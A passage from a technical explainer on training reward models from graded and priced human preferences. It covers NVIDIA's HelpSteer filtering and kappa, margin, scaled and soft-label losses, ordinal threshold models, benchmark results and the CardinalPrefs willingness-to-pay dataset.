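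Three to five people graded each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades. They dropped the 10% of pairs where those three grades spanned more than two points. For example, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. They averaged the three grades, rounded to the nearest whole number, and also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0. Of about 10,000 pairs, 7,118 remained.

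### What the agreement figures measure

To measure agreement, the team used quadratic-weighted kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{average squared difference between two annotators' grades}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}$$

Chance here means pairing grades at random while keeping the overall frequency of each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the difference between grades is squared, a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts as 36, one between −1 and 1 as 4, and one between 2 and 3 as 1.

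Kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs whose grades were widely spread, and to 0.878 after they dropped pairs whose grades averaged 0. The entire rise came from removing disagreement, since no one regraded any pairs.

The filtering also guarantees that, in every remaining pair, all the grades that counted favour the same response. Two grades with opposite signs can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of those two averages to 0 after rounding, so such pairs were removed.

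Agreement on direction alone can produce a high kappa. Suppose two annotators always prefer the same response but choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random. Their average squared difference would be 1.33, compared with 9.33 by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.86. The final kappa of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence that annotators agreed on strength.

The helpfulness ratings provide better evidence. The overall preference correlates at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. Much of that correlation also reflects direction, but the grades do seem to track something about size. The ratings differ by one point for 58.0% of slight preferences and by three or four points for 93.4% of strong ones. However, the ratings and grades are not independent, because the annotators rated both responses just before comparing them and may have carried the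 first judgment over into the second.

When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings do. That is plausible, but the processing, which keeps the three most similar grades, can also create consistency. If annotators saw no difference and tossed a coin between −1 and 1, three of them would all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. Without knowing how many people graded each of these pairs, we can't rule out that much of the 45.5% comes from chance. The rule about shorter answers would add some real but rather artificial consistency.

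A later experiment somewhat supports their reading. Of two reward models trained from the same starting model, the one trained on the comparisons scored 93.7 on a standard accuracy test, and the one trained on helpfulness ratings converted into comparisons scored 92.9.

Dropping pairs with widely spread grades also helped, at least by the same test. When Wang and colleagues put those pairs back, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the grades instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. But Thurstone used disagreement between judges to measure how far apart two items are. A pair on which annotators split between −1 and 1 is good evidence that the two responses are close, and a reward model trained without such pairs gets no examples where the gap should be near zero.

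### Three ways to use a grade

The plain Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use grades, so developers have to change it to train on them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released language models, subtracts a margin from the reward gap, with larger margins for higher grades. Wang and colleagues tried this with margins of 1, 2 and 3, and also tried their own method, which multiplies the loss by the grade. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) uses soft labels, which set a target probability that the preferred response wins, such as 0.95 for the highest grade, instead of assuming that it always wins.

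The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart when annotators graded one response "much better" than the other. The measure is how fast the loss falls as $d$ grows, where $d$ is the preferred response's current lead in reward.

| Loss | Formula | Push at $d=0$ | Push at $d=2$ | Push at $d=4$ | Gap where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | None |
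| Margin of 3 | $-\log\sigma(d-3)$ | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | None |
| Scaled by 3 | $-3\log\sigma(d)$ | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 | None |
| Soft label of 0.95 | $-0.95\log\sigma(d)-0.05\log\sigma(-d)$ | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 2.94 |

At a gap of 2, the plain loss gives an 88% chance that the annotator prefers the better response, and it pushes the scores apart with a strength equal to the remaining 0.12. Adding the margin makes the push six times as strong, because the loss treats the gap as −1. Scaling makes it three times as strong, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. With the soft label, the push is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07, and once the gap passes 2.94 the loss pulls the scores back together.

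Therefore, only the soft label sets a finite reward gap for a single pair. Margins and scaling make the gap grow faster for higher grades, but its final size depends on when training stops and what the model has learned from other pairs.

Conflicting comparisons can also limit the gap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that direct responses beat rambling ones in 840 of 1,000 comparisons and a reward model detects only directness. The plain loss gives a gap of 1.66. With scaling, the best gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the total grades of the wins and those of the losses. If all 840 wins are slight and all 160 losses are by "much better", the totals are 840 and 480, and the gap shrinks to 0.56. If all the wins are by "much better" and all the losses are slight, the gap grows to 2.76.

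Scaling can make a minority with strong preferences count for more, which plain comparisons can't do, but the maximum weight is 3. In the college chatbot example, suppose the 80% of users who would rather not hear about a grant said "slightly better" and the 20% who need it said "much better". The weighted vote would be 80 to 60 against mentioning it. The score would improve from −1.39 to −0.29, but the order would still be wrong. Reversing it would take a weight above 4.

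A margin has a different effect from scaling when comparisons conflict. If all 1,000 comparisons have a grade of 3, scaling leaves the gap at 1.66, because tripling every loss doesn't change which gap minimizes the total. The margin loss raises the gap to about 4.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means direct responses should win 99% of the time, but they won 84%, so the model's scores no longer predict how often people choose each response.

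Wang and colleagues give different reasons for scaling. If annotators graded a response "much better" and the model already scores it higher by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that the larger margin loss could move the model away from a correct prediction. If the model instead scores the wrong response higher by 3, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. They also expect fewer annotation errors among strong preferences, so weighting those pairs more should make training less sensitive to errors.

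### Who decides how far apart the grades are

Each method turns ordered grades into numbers, and in each case the developer chooses the numbers. Wang and colleagues' 1, 2 and 3 are equal steps. Apple's four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", have target probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. These are also evenly spaced, but the corresponding reward gaps, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are not:

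| Apple's grade | Target probability | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The top gap is 2.7 times the gap for "slightly better". If Apple had chosen a target of 0.99 for the top grade, the ratio would have been 4.2. Apple's team treats the targets as settings to choose, like a learning rate, and found that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin.

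Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, interpret such targets as the share of people who would prefer a response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75%. They assume only that annotators' labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A to B and the possible labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, then 60% of annotators might answer 1 and 40% might answer 0.5, which averages 0.8. Under this assumption, finer grades lead to the same reward model as plain choices given unlimited data, and the paper proves that they tighten a standard bound on error when data are limited. In the experiments, finer labels and a certain proportion of ties each improved accuracy.

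This treats strength of preference as agreement between annotators, which doesn't fit NVIDIA's instructions. If two answers are equally good except that one is shorter, every annotator who follows the instructions will call the shorter one slightly better. A target of 0.75 would treat that unanimous preference as a split. Annotators can also disagree about which of two answers to a political question is acceptable, with each side considering its own choice much better. A developer who wants to use grades as probabilities should therefore ask annotators about probabilities, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

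One can also check the targets against data. If each person prefers the better response with probability $p$, two people disagree $2p(1-p)$ of the time. Apple's targets therefore imply disagreement on about 10% of "significantly better" pairs, 26% of "better" pairs, 38% of "slightly better" pairs and 46% of "negligibly better" pairs. The 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* puts disagreement at 20% to 30% of the preference data overall, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. The targets could produce that range with a suitable mix of grades, but testing the spacing between them would require a second person's judgment on pairs at each grade.

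*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) calculates a target for each pair from separate quality ratings of the two responses. It multiplies the difference in ratings by a constant, treats the result as a reward gap and converts it into a probability. The reward gap for a nine-point difference is therefore three times the gap for a three-point difference. This assumes that the ratings form an interval scale, which Stevens warned against taking for granted. The team chose the constant that gave the best accuracy on held-out data, which depends on the order of the scores and not on their spacing.

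Other researchers estimate strength of preference without asking annotators for it. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same plain comparisons and averaged their score gaps for each pair. These averages help identify bad labels. The original label matched GPT-4's judgment 95.6% of the time for pairs with the largest gaps, but only 16.4% of the time for pairs with the most negative gaps. They then used the average gap as a margin or converted it into a soft label. The estimated strength still comes from ordinal data, because the annotators never stated how strong their preferences were.

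### What the accuracy results show

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher. The overall result is the average accuracy across four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning. All the models started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Some first learned to predict the helpfulness ratings, a form of training called regression.

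| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. In models trained from scratch, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the plain loss on difficult chat and 2.7 points higher on safety, but 1.9 points lower on reasoning. After a further adjustment to its weights, the best model scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

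The scaled loss scored higher in both columns, which is some evidence that grades help. But the differences are small, and with this many prompts, the sampling error on one score is roughly half a point. For each loss, Wang and colleagues also tried several learning rates, compared saved versions of the model, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This selection makes every score somewhat inflated and the differences less certain.

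Even a large difference in accuracy would show little about strength. Three reward models could all score the better response higher on every pair, and so have 100% accuracy, but differ in their margins. The first might have a margin of 0.1 on "slightly better" pairs and 5 on "much better" pairs, the second a margin of 2 on both, and the third the reverse of the first. Optimizing against the third model under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ would multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 148 on "slightly better" pairs, but by only 1.1 on "much better" pairs.

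Scaling may raise accuracy only by focusing training on pairs whose labels are more reliable. Weighting pairs by reliability alone might bring the same benefit. A more direct test of whether the model has learned strength would compare its average reward gaps on new pairs at each grade. Larger gaps at higher grades would show that it had learned the order of the grades, but not whether the gap for "much better" should be two or ten times as large as the gap for "slightly better." Ordinal regression estimates that spacing from the grades.

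The effect on the finished policy is also unclear. Wang and colleagues applied the three losses to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the policies scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with scaling, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points. Scaling led slightly on one other benchmark, and the margin led slightly on another. These differences are too small to support their conclusion that modelling strength matters. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to as much as 85.0, but they used only their best reward model, so the experiment doesn't compare different spacings.

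### What Meta did with its grades

Meta's experience also suggests that grades first helped with ordering responses. For Llama 2, annotators compared more than a million pairs and graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". The last grade also covered cases where they were unsure. On new pairs, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with the annotators 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% of the time, from the highest grade to the lowest. *Llama 2* reports that annotators also agree with each other more often on pairs with higher grades, so the grades carry some information about agreement, though they may measure other things too.

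Meta's researchers compared training with and without the margin and found that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. It also made the scores more extreme, as one would expect from a loss that keeps widening the gap between two scores long after the preferred response is ahead.

Meta then dropped the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit diminished as the data grew. This makes sense if the margin mainly helped the model learn the right order, since more comparisons do that too. The diminishing benefit doesn't settle whether the plain loss spaces the scores as well as the loss with a margin. Annotators still recorded four grades for Llama 3, but by Liu and colleagues' account, Meta used them only as a filter, discarding pairs with the two lower grades and treating "significantly better"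 and "better" alike in training.

Filtering this way avoids assigning numbers to the grades but discards the small differences. If every remaining pair has a clear winner and the loss treats them equally, the model gets little direct evidence about which responses deserve nearly equal scores. Other developers have kept collecting degrees of preference. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) extends graded comparisons to coding, science and languages other than English, and MultiPref also records how strongly annotators prefer a response.

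## Ordinal regression: learning the spacing between grades

Ordinal regression estimates the distances between grades from data, so developers don't have to choose them. It assumes that an annotator forms an impression of how much better one response is than the other, and that each grade covers a range of impressions. Statisticians call the boundaries between these ranges thresholds.

The idea is older than reward models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes versions from the 1960s that added a "no preference" option to Thurstone's model and to Bradley-Terry, and a 1992 paper by Alan Agresti that allowed any number of grades. In one example, 303 students in Vienna compared universities where they might spend a semester abroad. The fitted scale puts London 0.43 above Paris, in units of the noise, with thresholds at 0.15 and −0.15. A student whose impression of the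 difference falls between the thresholds has no preference. The model therefore predicts that 61% choose London, 28% choose Paris and 11% have no preference, compared with actual figures of 61%, 30% and 9%.

### From a reward gap to a grade

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply this model to reward learning. Let $s$ be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B. The annotator's impression is $s$ plus random noise from a logistic distribution. If a grade covers impressions from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

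$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-s)-\sigma(a-s)$$

NVIDIA's grades, with a middle grade for pairs that are about equal, need six thresholds. The table uses invented thresholds of -3, -1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Grade | Range of impressions | Probability if $s=0$ | Probability if $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | Above 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
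| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| B much better | Below −3 | 4.7% | 0.7% |

The likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator gave. If the rewards differ by 2 and the annotator said "A better", the loss is −log(0.354), or 1.04. The loss would be 1.31 for "A much better" and 5.01 for "B much better". Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to reduce this loss.

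For a single pair graded "A better", the loss is lowest when the gap is 2.25, the middle of the range. A wider gap would make "A much better" too likely. The top grade has no upper boundary, and its loss is $-\log\sigma(s-3)$. This is Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the margin is learned during training. As with Llama 2's loss, the loss for a single pair with the top grade keeps falling as the gap grows.

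The paper's second loss, the all-threshold loss, doesn't assign probabilities to grades. It penalises a reward gap for being on the wrong side of any threshold, or too close to one on the right side:

$$\sum_{\zeta\le a}-\log\sigma(s-\zeta)\;+\;\sum_{\zeta\ge b}-\log\sigma(\zeta-s)$$

Here $\zeta$ stands for each threshold in turn. For the same pair, this loss is 1.10 for "A better", 2.10 for "A much better" and 14.10 for "B much better", so it penalises a complete reversal much more heavily than the likelihood loss does. The gap that minimises the loss also differs. For "A better", it is about 2.6, because the five thresholds below the range push the gap up and only one pushes it down. The same grades and thresholds can therefore produce different rewards, depending on the loss.

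### When the model fits every grade

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a reward model places every pair's gap in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as that number grows. In the example, doubling everything gives a gap of 4 between thresholds of 3 and 6, and the probability of "A better" rises from 35% to 61%. Multiplying by ten instead raises it to 99%. Training can always reduce the loss further, so there is no solution that minimizes it.

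Perfectly ordered grades don't determine the ratios between thresholds either. A gap of 20 has a loss of nearly zero when the thresholds on either side of it are 15 and 30, and so does a gap of 100 when they are 15 and 300. The model learns spacing from annotators' inconsistency, as Thurstone's does, so if it can fit every grade without noise, the data don't determine the spacing.

Human annotators are inconsistent, and a large model trained on one grade per pair can memorise much of that inconsistency. In one run, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted about 85% of its training grades exactly, but about 55% of held-out grades. Without a restraint, its thresholds grew throughout training, and the rewards grew with them.

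The remedy is to add $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This also restrains the rewards, since the gaps have to stay between the thresholds. With $\lambda=1$, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With $\lambda=0.1$, they took longer and moved in sudden jumps, which were largest for the outer thresholds. The best values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. The penalty therefore helps set the scale of the rewards and may also distort the ratios, because squaring makes it pull hardest on the outer thresholds.

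### Thresholds measured in units of noise

Suppose annotators compare a coding assistant's responses by how many minutes of fixing each would save. They call one response "slightly better" than another if it saves at least 5 minutes more, "better" from 15 minutes and "much better" from 30. If the errors in their estimates follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 10 minutes, then with enough data the model would learn the thresholds in the table, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. For a more careful team with the same cutoffs but errors half as large, it would learn thresholds of 1, 3 and 6.

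The rewards also change. A response that saves the programmer 20 minutes leads by 2 in reward with the first team's grades and by 4 with the second's. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$, policy training would multiply the odds of that response by about 7 in the first case and 55 in the second. A developer could correct for this by doubling $\beta$ in the second case, but would first need to know that the second team was twice as consistent.

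The ratios are the same for both teams, so we can learn something from them about how annotators use the words. "Much better" starts at twice the difference that "better" does. But this holds only if the errors are equally large on every kind of prompt, and even then we can't tell whether saving 30 minutes matters twice as much as saving 15. Strength of preference here means the degree annotators state, measured relative to their own inconsistency.

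People also differ in how readily they use the extreme grades. Cattelan notes that a threshold model can give each person, or each group of people, their own thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues use the same thresholds for everyone. If half the annotators choose "much better" freely and the other half rarely do, their model treats much of that difference as noise.

NVIDIA's processing also affects the unit, because averaging only the three most similar grades hides much of the disagreement that the model relies on to measure distance. Annotators had no tie option, so a middle grade of 0 in this dataset can only be an average of opposing preferences.

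### What the experiments found

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. They compared their losses against methods that use margins, scaling or soft labels, testing on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The better and worse responses differ more subtly in RM-Bench. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

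| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Likelihood loss, mirrored thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Likelihood loss, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

"Mirrored" means that the thresholds for preferring B are the negatives of those for preferring A. This version did best overall, but it came first in only seven of the twelve comparisons.

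The version with symmetric thresholds beats the one with separate thresholds by more than three points, which is a surprisingly large lead. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetrical. But three extra thresholds hardly make a model with billions of parameters more likely to overfit, and they used only one random seed throughout, so some of the difference may come from chance variation between runs.

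Their test of robustness to mistakes also suggests that results vary considerably by chance. They randomly moved different shares of the training grades up or down one level, which almost never reverses a preference. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original grades, 80.8% with three-quarters of them moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. Moving more grades is unlikely to improve accuracy, so the rise of nearly four points between the last two results is probably mostly noise, and it is larger than the best method's lead over scaling. The test also shows that a model can do well on this benchmark even when its training grades have lost much of their information about how strong each preference is.

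Predicting the grades themselves is a more direct test. On new HelpSteer3 pairs, the Llama model came within one level of the annotators' grade about 85% of the time. A model could match that without distinguishing strong preferences from weak ones. If it picked the right response 85% of the time and always predicted "better", it would be within one level on 85% of the pairs with a preferred response, because "slightly better" and "much better" are both one level away.

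The model predicted 55% of grades exactly, which is better evidence. A model that got the direction right 85% of the time and always guessed the same degree would reach 55% only if about 65% of pairs had that degree. The results were much weaker on HelpSteer2's test pairs, where 29.7% of predictions were exactly right and 72.5% were within one level.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train an ordinary reward model first and fit thresholds to it afterwards. On HelpSteer2, the best of these models predicted only 16.1% of grades exactly, and the scaled model missed by 2.67 levels on average. Always answering "about equal" would do that badly only if at least two-thirds of the pairs had the top grade. However, the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same pairs the models had trained on, where a model's gaps tend to be larger than on new pairs, so fitting them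 to fresh pairs would be a fairer test.

On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors and the ordinal model made 282. That comparison doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the comparison of error sizes does. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 3.83 on average, against 0.50 for the ordinal model. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. However, the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, and nothing comparable limits the plain model's. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by eight would produce a similar reduction without changing any rankings.

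None of this shows whether the grades are equally spaced. *Beyond Binary Preferences* plots how the thresholds change during training but doesn't report their final values, so it neither supports nor contradicts NVIDIA's weights of 1, 2 and 3. Even exact thresholds wouldn't give a single number for "much better", because that grade covers a range with no upper limit. A researcher could test whether the spacing is equal by forcing the thresholds to be evenly spaced and checking whether the model predicts new grades less accurately.

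### Whether a higher grade means a larger gap

In threshold models, annotators give higher grades more often when the gap between two items is larger. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, study a model in which the gap determines how often each item wins but is unrelated to the size of the winning grade, so grades only add noise. Suppose A wins 73% of the time and the three grades are equally common whichever item wins. Averaging the grades then takes about 21% more comparisons than counting wins to reach the same ratio of signal to noise. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, ranking items by the sum of their results is more accurate when the grades are discarded.

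They base the model partly on the rarity of extreme grades in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. A threshold model also makes extreme grades rare when most gaps are small, so this pattern doesn't distinguish the two models, but Llama 2's results do. If grades were unrelated to gaps, a reward model should agree with annotators equally often at every grade, but Meta's agreed much more often at the higher ones. Grades in this kind of data therefore contain information about the gap, though simply averaging them may still add more noise than information.

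### Spacing from a crowd, a rating scale or nothing

Liu and colleagues avoid thresholds by defining each grade as a share of the population, such as 75% for "slightly better". The spacing therefore comes from the logistic link function and the percentages in the instructions, if annotators' labels average out to the true share. Liu and colleagues object that threshold models add parameters that are hard to tune, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Learning the thresholds answers much of the first objection, but someone still has to choose $\lambda$.

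Their experiments show that finer grades help when the assumption about averages is true. They used an existing reward model to calculate the share of people who would prefer each response, then generated labels that averaged to that share. With a small Llama model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% with two possible labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The experiments don't test whether human annotators can tell when 75% of people would prefer a response.

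*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* assigns grades to individual responses. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the chosen response's rating is higher than the rejected one's. The training loss depends only on which rating is higher, so changing the 9 to a 10 or a 100 would not change the loss. However, the final reward is the average rating, which treats the steps between ratings as equal.

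That choice can determine which response ranks higher. Suppose one response is equally likely to get a 5 or a 9 and another always gets a 7, so both average 7. If the step from 8 to 9 counted double, the first would average 7.5 and rank higher, though the training loss would be the same.

An optional second stage adds labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which steer responses towards ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. On RewardBench, this halved the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. The labels partly tie the scale to absolute quality, but the developers chose to make the three regions equally wide.

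*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does not fix the spacing between grades in advance. People watch a simulated robot and rate each attempt, for example as bad, neutral or good. Training takes one attempt from each class, adds up each attempt's predicted rewards and ranks the totals. It then reduces the squared difference between those ranks and the human ratings. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so the method uses a smooth approximation to work out which way to adjust the rewards.

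Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no mistakes and the approximation is good enough, the solutions are exactly the reward functions that put the classes in the right order. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 for the three classes are a solution, and so are 0, 1 and 100. The researchers consider this range of solutions an advantage, because an earlier method that set boundaries between the classes in advance could exclude the person's true reward function. But the range also means that any spacing in the learned rewards comes from the network and its training.

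They also trained robots on the learned rewards, a more practical test than checking accuracy on pairs. With simulated ratings, their method led to higher final performance than every alternative in four of six tasks. In a study with eight people, who chose from 4 to 12 classes, it beat the earlier method on both tasks. The rewards were therefore useful for training even though their spacing was undetermined, at least on tasks such as walking and reaching, where the researchers could measure success directly.

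## CardinalPrefs: annotators put a price on an improvement

Annotators can also express the strength of a preference as an amount of money, without grades or thresholds. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum of MIT asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and released the answers as a dataset called CardinalPrefs. Strength of preference here means how important the improvement is.

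### Why wins on each prompt are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum's main example has two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 99.6.

They prove that no algorithm can choose the preferred model for every combination of developer preferences and available models if it sees only which response is better on each prompt.

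The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both points, but one cares more about medicine and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm has to choose the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

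Grades can fail in the same way. Both developers might call the medical answer "much better" and each of ten changes in style "slightly better", yet disagree about whether the ten changes make up for the medical error.

The proof assumes that the developer must make trade-offs. If training could produce a model with both the better medical answer and the better poem, wins would be enough to identify it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation prompts while training a model with DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. This was only one training run, and another model within reach might have lowered the loss on every prompt.

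The theorem also rules out only a guarantee for every possible preference, so an algorithm can still choose well most of the time. Suppose two models differ on three prompts, one model wins on two of them, and the importance of each prompt is drawn independently from the same distribution. The model with more wins is better 5/6 of the time if the distribution is uniform, and 3/4 of the time if it is exponential. Counting wins does worse when a few prompts matter far more than the rest, as in the medical example.

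Finally, the theorem assumes that annotators always choose the better response. Real annotators are inconsistent, and Thurstone's method uses that inconsistency to estimate distances.

### Frequency and importance

Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often annotators choose a response does not measure how strongly they prefer it. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both about the same reward gap. If 99% choose correctly in each pair, both gaps are 4.6.

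Collecting more choices wouldn't separate the two pairs. Bradley-Terry assumes that choices are equally noisy on every pair, but a spelling error is easy to see, so people choose consistently even though they hardly care about it. The medical error can even get the smaller gap. If it takes some expertise to spot and only 70% of annotators choose the safe answer, its gap is 0.85, less than a fifth of the spelling error's. Prices don't solve this problem, because an annotator who doesn't notice a lethal dose won't pay to avoid it.

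They also object that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. This argument is weaker because reward models pool evidence from similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues take the practical success of RLHF as a sign that pooling works to some extent. But pooling can only recover how often people choose one kind of response over another, so the objection about spelling and medical errors still applies.

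### From a price to a reward

Each annotator put the better response on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay.

Let $w$ be the price of moving from response $y$ to response $y'$. The reward model then minimises the squared error

$$\sum \big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

For a single pair priced at 3, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by 3, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing them apart. When comparisons conflict, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the average price, counting prices as negative when annotators prefer the other response. Suppose 840 annotators would pay \$0.50 for the direct response and 160 would pay \$3 for the rambling one. The average is −\$0.06, so the reward model that detects only directness gives the rambling response a slightly higher reward. In the earlier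 example, with the same numbers of annotators, scaling the loss by grades of 1 and 3 left the direct response 0.56 ahead.

Averages are also sensitive to mistakes. If one of those 160 annotators had typed 300 instead of 3, the average would have moved from −\$0.06 to −\$0.36.

Whitfill and Slocum also adapt DPO to prices and call the result cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO). It replaces the two rewards with quantities calculated from the policy:

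$$\sum\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-w\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the policy should multiply the odds of the better response by $e$ (about 2.7) when the price is 0.1, and by about 148 when the price is 0.5.

The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so a \$5 improvement is worth five \$1 improvements. Under that assumption, Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the average of the fitted rewards selects the preferred model, provided the prices are accurate and cover every prompt and response. They also prove that, if the developer's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, the rewards can have a different zero point for each prompt but need the same unit for all of them. Money provides this common unit, which cannot be recovered from comparisons within a prompt. How much the common unit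 helps depends on the training algorithm, since some algorithms rescale rewards within each prompt and so discard the differences between prompts.

Linearity is reasonable for small amounts, because someone who pays \$1 to avoid a clumsy sentence is not noticeably poorer afterwards. But people can't pay more than they can raise, which limits the price they can put on avoiding a lethal answer. That limit is still far higher than the top grade on NVIDIA's scale.

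### Five labellers and 25,000 pairs

CardinalPrefs contains prices for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic published. Five labellers set the prices, some undergraduates and some freelancers with experience labelling language model responses. They earned about \$15 an hour and said informally that adding a price made each comparison take 6% to 10% longer.

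In one high-priced example, a labeller valued a proper list of data structures at 6.34 more than a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a low-priced example, two acceptable explanations of the nuclear family differed by 0.13. These prices look sensible, but two examples can't show that the scale is right.

Each training pair has only one labeller's price. On a small separate set, labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum don't report how close two labellers' prices were when they chose the same response. The dataset also mixes two versions of the question, since labellers sometimes gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of dollar amounts.

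Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the prices contained more than noise by training one model on prices and another on choices alone, then comparing each model's reward gaps with the prices for new pairs. The price-trained model's mean squared error was 56% lower. They conclude that prices contain information about strength of preference that Bradley-Terry doesn't recover from choices.

Part of that reduction may come from a difference of units. A model trained on choices cannot learn how many units of reward correspond to a dollar. If the true prices are 1, 2 and 3 and the model's reward gaps are 3, 6 and 9, every ratio is right, but the mean squared error is 18.7. The other model learned the unit because it was trained to minimise this same kind of error.

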